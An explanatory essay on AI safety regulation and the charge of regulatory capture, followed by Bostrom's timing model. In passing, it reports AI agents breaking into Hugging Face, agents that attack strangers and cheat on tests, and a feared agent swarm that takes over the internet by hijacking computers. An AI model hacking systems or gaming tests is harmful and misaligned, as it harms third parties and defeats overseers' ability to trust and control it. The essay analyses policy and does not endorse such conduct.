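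Companies near the line also have a reason to stay small. A company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit makes about $50 million just below the line. Once it crosses, it has to reach $600 million in revenue before it makes that much again. French labor law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 employees, and France has unusually many firms with 49. The effect is probably weaker in AI because companies grow so fast. One that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $600 million in about three months.

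Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a start-up can afford, because many AI start-ups rely on investors' money. If training a model costs $100 million, a rule that costs $10 million to follow adds a tenth to the cost of entering the market. That burden is significant, but much smaller than 20% of revenue suggests.

### Whom the current laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen an exemption of this kind, while the European Union took a different approach. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

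| Law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Revenue above $500 million | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same | Same | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
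| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations, whatever their revenue | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts the revenue of affiliated companies toward its $500 million test, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company can't claim the exemption. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year. They also share the state's cost of running the program.

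Smaller developers that train a model above the computing threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let employees raise safety concerns. The section on fines for breaking these duties names only large developers.

Under California's revenue test, a company that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained one of the world's most powerful models would still count as small if it sold nothing. New York's legislature originally planned to close this gap by covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the amended law uses California's test instead.

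Exempting smaller companies to protect competition can weaken protection against disasters, because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. The findings in another Illinois bill, SB 3261, acknowledge that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024.

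The effect of computing thresholds also changes over time. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in five years, and companies that are now well below the threshold will cross it. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations and so stay below the threshold.

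Under the EU's act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models above the higher threshold must also test them and reduce large-scale risks. A small company with one powerful model has the same main duties as Google, and a fine could take a larger share of its revenue. The maximum is €15 million for a company with €50 million in annual revenue, or 30%, compared with 3% for a giant. Officials must keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to face the maximum. Still, the European rules are closer than the American ones to what Andreessen feared.

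Even laws that don't address catastrophic risks can burden small firms. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data, with no exemption for small companies.

### Licenses, audits and standards

A license is the measure most likely to protect incumbents, because a newcomer can't sell anything until an official approves it. In 2023 Altman proposed licensing AI systems above a certain level of capability, while saying he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). If approval took six months, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, while a start-up with no other product would have to pay its staff and rent with no income.

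Disclosure rules involve no such wait. A developer in Illinois can publish its report on the day it releases the model. From 2027 large developers must also file a statement with the state before they operate there. This requirement slightly resembles a license, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

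The main burden Illinois adds to the common model is the outside audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and few people have that expertise. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired most of them, a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue might pay a great deal for an audit or struggle to get one. This would work the same way as Alcoa's alleged contracts with the utilities, even if nobody intended it.

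The audit also checks whether a developer has met the act's requirements and followed its own plan, so a developer with lax standards could pass. Because the maximum fine is low, an audit may matter less to a large firm than it seems. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company that ignored the rule and was fined $1 million for a single first violation could save $9 million, not counting the damage to its reputation.

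Developers in Illinois must explain how they build "industry-consensus best practices" into their plans. Large companies will probably do much to define those practices. Yandle mentions a medieval precedent, in which the weavers of London got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. Puller (2006) studied a modern version, in which firms develop new technology partly to influence regulators' standards. If a firm shows that it can cheaply meet a stricter standard, regulators may impose it on rivals who can't. The firm also risks that regulators will keep raising its own obligations.

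An AI company that invents an expensive but effective safety test could be in this position. If the test became compulsory, the company's competitors would be worse off, and the public might be much safer.

### Liability, open models and antitrust

Ordinary liability can favor small firms. If an AI system causes a billion dollars of damage, a company worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, while a giant may have to pay for all of it. The small company therefore has less reason to be careful. A rule that made every developer buy insurance would reduce this advantage, because the premium would reflect the whole risk.

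A liability shield can favor large developers over small ones. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would protect frontier developers from liability for the gravest harms if they had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield would cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A smaller developer whose model caused the same harm would have no such protection. SB 315, by contrast, leaves existing rights to sue intact but doesn't create new ones.

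Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so a rule requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model would make open release impossible and help companies that sell access to closed ones. None of the laws in the table contains such a rule. Illinois requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models, but developers remain free to release them. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose large-scale risks.

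Start-ups that modify an open model may still be unsure whether a developer's duties apply to them. Illinois counts the computing used in a model's original training as well as in later changes. Its wording could mean that a start-up counts as a frontier developer if it makes small changes to a very large model that somebody else trained. The European Commission's guidance is clearer, since it generally applies a developer's duties only to those who use more than a third of the original computing power to modify a model.

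An exemption for open models can be a disadvantage too. Techdirt describes a voluntary American program in which developers give the federal government new models up to 30 days before release. The White House secretly tests how well the models can hack and shares them with agencies and selected companies. Open models are reportedly excluded. Their developers avoid the testing but may miss out on customers who want a government-tested model.

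Antitrust waivers would let rival AI companies make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. An agreement to develop AI more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less, even if everyone who signs it is worried about safety. If five leading companies postponed their next models by a year, each could keep selling its current one without having to outspend the others. But companies outside the agreement could use the year to catch up. The five would gain most if the government made outsiders follow the agreement too.

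Congress could offer AI companies narrower protection than a general antitrust waiver. In 1984 it passed a law that limits the antitrust damages joint research ventures can face if they disclose their plans to the government. A similar law for AI could protect companies that share safety tests while leaving agreements on prices or release dates open to challenge.

### Capture that leaves the rules weak

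Andreessen feared strict rules that large companies had helped to write. Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about too little regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials discuss. These are the opinions of a small group and can't establish how often such capture happened.

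*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes one way safety rules might protect large firms. Companies can present their own safety tests and training methods as solutions, and so steer officials toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why officials might go along with this. AI changes quickly, a few companies have most of the money, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for advice.

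Large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of asking for new barriers, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper also warns that incumbents from other industries might capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, for example, could press for a ban on AI legal advice, which would protect their fees but deny help to a tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

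Some people who support regulation distrust the companies too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some advocates of a pause share that distrust. They want the largest developers to stop, and they fear a system that lets a company continue as long as it tests its models and shows that it has reduced the risks. A company with hundreds of safety researchers could nearly always produce the required documents, while a university or a start-up might have to give up. The system would then stop everyone except the companies most likely to build something dangerous. One former OpenAI employee who supports a pause has said that disillusionment over this was part of why he left.

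The state laws avoid half of that outcome because their heaviest duties fall on the largest companies, but they don't make those companies stop either. In Illinois, a developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and no official can halt a training run because of what the model might do. The Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't cover the risks of a military project. The European Commission has more power because it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though this would do little about an open model that people had already downloaded.

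## Whether AI companies' warnings serve the companies

By the fall of 2026 the leading AI companies were themselves calling for restraint, and critics accused them of seeking protection from competitors. The dispute began with Dario Amodei's September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) endorsed it within 48 hours. Within another day, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

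Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Since the summer AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of that kind could take over the internet by hijacking computers in bulk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
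2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

David Sacks answered the next day, in the post that Townhall printed. He told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel, and of wanting an approval process to replace product liability. He also called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He said that slowing down on their own would earn them goodwill, but that otherwise he would conclude the essay was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

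Sacks had been alleging regulatory capture for over a year without denying the danger. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that companies were exaggerating it beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In March 2026 he acknowledged that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. That was a large concession, because someone who wants a licensing office out of conviction may be mistaken but isn't scheming for commercial gain.

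### Checking the charges

Sacks was wrong to call the antitrust problem a pretense. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, a large American firm, reached a similar view in *AI Pacing Agreements*, because a court could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

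Five days after Sacks's post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though it argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

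The companies' need for a waiver doesn't make it a good idea. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Sacks's main point also holds, since no antitrust law stops one company from slowing down by itself. The difficulty for Amodei is that a company that does this falls behind. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible description of the problem, but a cartel would want the same arrangement.

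Amodei's later writing on liability contradicts Sacks. A second Townhall column criticized the September essay for leaving out liability. In his November sequel, Amodei wrote that safety rules should not weaken existing liability and that complying with them should not shield a company from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval (Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

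METR has indirect ties to Anthropic. According to The American Conservative, METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to want a second evaluator. To show that METR is biased, critics would need to point to a finding in which it went easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

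Hot Air went further in December and claimed that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' relatives directly control all the institutions that would do the checking. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as a second evaluator counts against that claim. But Accenture has a different conflict of interest. The American Conservative says it will receive $1 billion over five years, so it could lose $200 million a year by offending its client. The same conflict arises when companies pay their own financial auditors.

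Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks the evaluators will be too weak. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to bank supervisors, who matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. The evaluators also got less access than Amodei promised. According to Zvi, the companies let them in but withheld some of the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

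Some of the claims about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, are wrong or prove little. Townhall's column says Senator Sanders introduced a bill within days of Coxon's posts, as if they had prompted it. But Malone News, which is also hostile to the companies, reports that Sanders announced the bill on September 3 and introduced it the next day. Townhall adds that 76% of a sample of accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, which means little without the same figure for other posts that spread worldwide. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted, which shows that he had spoken to a reporter first, as people who accuse their employers often do.

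The critics were right about the share offering. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company listed on the Nasdaq in November. Hot Air puts the company's value at listing at about $1.5 trillion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had boasted to investors of a $30 trillion market and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. He grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

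### What each motive predicts

Critics attribute three different motives to the companies, and these predict different conduct.

| Alleged motive | Conduct it predicts | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hype: a machine that could kill everyone must be worth buying | Dramatic claims around launches and share sales, and quick releases | Holding products back, or publicizing failures that put customers off |
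| Distraction from present harms | Talk of distant dangers, and resistance to lawsuits over current products | Loud warnings about jobs, and support for liability |
| Shutting out rivals | Support for costly rules that reach start-ups, and no slowdown until the law binds everyone | Exemptions for small firms, or slowing down alone |

The theory that AI companies issue warnings to distract people from harms such as job losses fits Anthropic worst. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told CBS News in 2025 (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A company trying to distract people from job losses would be unlikely to say that on national television, or to ask Congress to leave it open to lawsuits.

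There is more support for the view that the warnings work as hype. CBS put Anthropic's value at $183 billion in November 2025, and a year later it was about eight times as much. The company's products could explain the whole rise, but the warnings clearly didn't scare investors away. Amodei's sequel, an essay about safety, also served as an advertisement to investors, whether or not he meant it to. When he published it on November 30, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), investors had noticed a passage in which he said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude, its AI model, had sped up the work.

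However, hype doesn't easily explain why Amodei dwells on agents that attack strangers and cheat on tests, since few companies want to hand their customer records to such a system. Sacks himself says that the market punishes models that behave in unauthorized ways, and he concludes that slowing down to fix them is good business. If he is right, the public gets safer models from a company pursuing its own profit, and accusing a company of that is much milder than accusing it of fearmongering.

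Whether the rules would shut out rivals depends on whom they cover. Amodei wants his law to apply only to frontier developers, not smaller companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, as objecting that such rules still let incumbents "write the rules and close the club behind them". Argil would probably be exempt, but a start-up that trained a model near the frontier would face requirements that the incumbents had helped to design.

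A waiting period is the proposal most likely to affect which companies lead. Amodei wants a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Suppose the leader produces a new generation every six months and a follower is one generation behind. If a three-month wait applies only to the leader, its generations take nine months each and the follower catches up after 18 months, but if the wait applies to both, the follower stays behind. Since the law would cover every company at or near the frontier, it could help a distant challenger while making it harder for the closest rivals to overtake one another. The charge that warnings serve the companies is most plausible here, because Anthropic has more to gain from holding off Google than from putting a video start-up out of business.

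### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who has written about AI risk for over a decade, first on Slate Star Codex, published the fullest defense in October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander also has a side in this dispute, since in 2025 he helped write a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the examples he cites.

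He relies on AI Impacts' survey of researchers for outside opinion. Just over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and that Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI.

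This refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products, but they may still be using it for that purpose. A sugar company might likewise pay to publicize an honest study of the harm done by fat because the study helps it sell sugar. Alexander also claims that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but he gives no figures for insiders. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on July 28, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped to shape the letter, so it wasn't entirely a protest against management.

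People who left at a cost to themselves are better evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take vested shares from former staff, but Kokotajlo had refused before he knew that. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Coxon's short time at Anthropic, no more than four months according to Townhall, makes his sacrifice look larger, because technology companies usually make new staff wait a year for their first shares and he left about two months before the company went public. Townhall treats the short stay as a reason to discount him.

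Coxon may have gained in other ways, such as fame or a career in advocacy. But if he was part of a marketing campaign, he gave up a fortune to raise the value of shares he no longer had, and Anthropic, while preparing to sell stock, welcomed an accusation that it was gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but kept his job, so Hubinger's statement is weaker evidence against the marketing theory.

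### Whether an old belief can become convenient

Good documentary evidence supports Alexander's second argument. A 62-page transcript from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, shows Amodei discussing with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

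People can come to profit from a belief they already held. Suppose a surgeon has sincerely believed since medical school that a certain operation works, and later buys a clinic that performs it. Owning the clinic may keep her from noticing evidence against the operation, and may affect how often she recommends it and to whom. Similarly, the head of an AI company might sincerely fear AI, yet the policies they call for might drift toward whatever suits the company.

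A change in Amodei's demands invites suspicion. He wrote in September that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was at the front. Either the stronger models or Anthropic's stronger position could explain his change of mind.

But Amodei supported cooperation between rivals before he had a lead over them. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped other organizations could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. The theory of capture can't explain why Amodei wanted roughly the same policy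 when he had no company of his own to protect.

The same story shows that one leader's sincerity may matter little. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander says that Brockman's side usually got its way. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander described a hope that DeepMind would gather the world's AI talent under cautious leaders, but he doubted whether those ideals still had any power, since Google had been taking away DeepMind's independence. A company with worried founders can still behave like any other, because investors who have paid for growth expect to get it.

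Amodei's fortune also depends far more on the reassurance that Anthropic can build this technology safely than on the warning about its dangers. He argues in his November essay that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example, and that this works better when Anthropic leads. By that reasoning, nearly every commercial success for Anthropic is also a success for safety. Zvi found no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or of how he would find out if it weren't. Critics who look for self-interest in the frightening parts of Amodei's essays may be more likely to find it in the reassuring parts.

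### Whether the plot would be foolish

Alexander's third argument is the weakest, because companies do sometimes ask for regulation and profit from it. The Chicago meatpackers are a partial answer to Trump's question about industries that sought their own ruin. According to Malone News, they had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. When Congress tightened inspection in 1906, they got the Treasury to keep paying for the inspectors, and their smaller competitors had to comply too.

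Amodei's proposal is riskier for the companies, because it would let authorities block their releases and even their internal training, with no guarantee of a friendly regulator. The alarm has already led to an antitrust suit against them and a bill to ban superintelligence. Townhall itself cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing would warn investors about a backlash against AI, though companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings.

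The plot is risky, but whether it would be foolish depends on the odds, so one can't rule it out just by calling it dumb. Suppose the alarm creates a 5% chance of a ban that wipes out a company worth $1.5 trillion. The expected loss is $75 billion. If the alarm also creates a 50% chance of rules that favor the company, the plot breaks even when those rules are worth $150 billion, or a tenth of the company's value. A ruthless executive might take that bet. If the chance of a ban were 20%, he would refuse it unless he expected the rules to add at least 40% to the company's value.

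### Bills and election money

Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047, its best chance to get strict rules, suggests that it has not always wanted such rules in order to hurt its rivals. California's legislature passed the bill, which addressed catastrophic risk, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI wrote a letter against it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Anthropic first opposed the bill and then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while adding that it was not certain.

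The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53 before it passed in 2025. OpenAI said afterwards that it could live with the law. Sacks, the advisor, called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly favored thresholds that protect start-ups, which is close to the opposite of what the accusation of regulatory capture would predict.

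Amodei's position on state laws in general fits the charge better. In a 2025 essay in the New York Times, he opposed a ten-year halt to state regulation and argued that a patchwork of state rules was better than none. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* described this as an incumbent's attempt to escape competition. A company with many lawyers can indeed follow 50 sets of rules more easily. Clark said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had turned to California because Congress was slow.

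OpenAI has moved further than Anthropic. On September 9, 2026, its policy chief, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News. But its president, Brockman, is one of the main backers of Leading the Future, the campaign against strict AI laws. OpenAI may be hoping for mild rules, or the two men may disagree, as Brockman and Amodei did in 2017.

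Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for regulation. Leading the Future, on the other side, started with five times as much. Anthropic also spent $910,000 on direct lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, but Meta and Google spent more, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Most of the industry's money has gone to opposing safety rules, whereas we would expect most of it to support them if they were a reliable way for large AI companies to get richer.

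### The pauses of 2026 and what they cost

Delays are more informative than endorsements because a company has to give something up to delay. Holland & Knight recount that after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and stopped work on its next model for a time. These decisions are evidence against the idea that the warnings are hype, since a company that only wanted to look powerful would have kept building. They are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed and could expect lawsuits if the next model hacked a customer.

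Anthropic's delay is a better test because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The company moved the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the work wasn't finished. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, although Demis Hassabis had endorsed the slowdown in September.

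If a company earns $60 billion a year and its next model would raise that by a tenth, a six-week delay costs it roughly $700 million. It could lose much more if customers switched to Google and stayed there. But a reputation for care is also worth money, and investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as much of a sacrifice. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which at a value of $1.5 trillion is about $75 billion, although shares move for many reasons and Anthropic's had been unstable since the listing.

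The timing also limits what can be inferred from the delay. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and it announced the hold on releases only after it had sold its shares. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company is testing a 14-day waiting period on itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose on everyone. This is consistent with a company that believes in the rule but fears losing ground, and also with one that wants credit while giving up little.

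In September, Sacks had set a test of slowing down without waiting for Washington. By the end of November, Anthropic had passed it, at least in a small way, without an antitrust waiver, though it was still asking for legislation. The request also came after the midterm elections, which makes it less likely to have been an election-season stunt, though Democrats were about to take control of Congress and might be more receptive. Hot Air took the November announcement as further proof of a scheme. Critics who would have said the same if Anthropic had changed nothing aren't basing their judgment on what it did.

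### The interests of those who oppose restraint

Opponents of restraint have at least as much money at stake. Sacks, a venture capitalist, says that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, have sold most of their AI holdings, but in July 2025 Craft invested in Vultron, a start-up whose AI tools serve government contractors. tportal reported that Vultron's announcement described Craft as co-founded by the White House AI adviser. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found his worry about regulatory capture by others hard to take seriously. His financial interests don't make his points about METR or antitrust law wrong.

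Nvidia earns money when companies train more models, so nearly any slowdown would hurt it. It also wants to sell chips abroad, while Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic's interests here are unusually clear, because export controls hold back Chinese competitors without costing Anthropic anything. The theory that AI companies propose rules to shut out rivals fits export controls better than it fits audits, though critics of Amodei's safety proposals mention export controls less.

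On the other side, Sacks warns that China will win if Washington makes models wait for approval, but in March he complained about needing permission to sell chips abroad as well as to release models. Alexander argued in an earlier essay, summarized in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to training costs, but he estimated that chip exports could cut America's advantage in computing power from thirtyfold to less than twofold. If those figures are roughly right, someone who mainly feared China would worry about chip exports first. Selling chips and avoiding rules are both good for business, so self-interest explains support for both better than fear of China does.

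Mark Zuckerberg argued on July 28 that giving everybody superintelligence would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future. Meta gives away some of its models, and a regulator who could block releases would threaten that strategy. Meta's interest is the opposite of Anthropic's. If Zuckerberg's motive were purely commercial, Meta would probably support openness only while it was behind its competitors. Altman supports both sides to some extent, since OpenAI sells closed models but backs investment in open ones.

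Andreessen Horowitz, which helps finance Leading the Future, owns part of OpenAI as well as start-ups that rules might burden, so its investments don't clearly explain its opposition to strict laws. It may believe what it says, or its other holdings may matter more to it than its stake in OpenAI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, but LeCun was publicly dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded it. If Amodei's words from 2013 show that he didn't invent his fear for profit, LeCun's early statements show the same about his lack of worry. However, LeCun worked for Meta for much of that time, and Meta had an interest in people staying calm.

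## Who pays when AI is slowed down

Delay costs AI companies sales, but critics who object to restraint on moral grounds are usually worried about other people. A patient may die a year before a cure arrives, and a poor family may wait longer for a cheap tutor or doctor. If the people calling for restraint are mostly healthy and comfortable, the delay will harm others more than it harms them.

Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to spread concern about AI risk, makes the most careful version of this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse aging, so going without it is dangerous too.

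Bostrom takes a person-affecting view here, meaning he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for other work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

### Where the 97% comes from

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let p be the risk that the launch kills everyone, L0 the years people can expect to live without superintelligence, and L1 the years they can expect if the launch succeeds. Never launching gives L0 years, and launching gives (1 − p) × L1. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

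p < 1 − L0/L1

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence (L0) and would have 1,400 if it arrives and goes well (L1). With those numbers, developing it raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When a reader objected, Bostrom replied in the comments on the paper's forum version that he wasn't calling a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise if the risk were below that limit.

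Both numbers are rough. He gets 40 by subtracting the world's median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. He gets 1,400 by assuming that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400. He admitted to another reader that he had picked this number somewhat arbitrarily.

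The limit depends little on the exact figure as long as it is large. It would be 96% for 1,000 years and 98% for 2,000 years. The limit depends much more on whether superintelligence would defeat aging at all. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

### What the later models change

A temporary delay is also possible, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The table gives the best wait when the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

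| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

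Discounting the future lengthens the wait because distant centuries count for less, while dying soon remains almost as bad. The wait is shorter if life after success would be better. Launching on the best date can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, someone who starts from a 50% risk would launch when it had fallen to about 21%.

Slow safety research can also be a reason to launch early. If the risk fell by only 1% of its level each year, people in the first model would do best to launch at once, even at a 50% risk, because they would gain so little by waiting.

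Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk today is 50%. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause in this scenario comes after the system exists and lasts 1.3 years. If people could also shorten the five years of development, they would do best to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years at the end.

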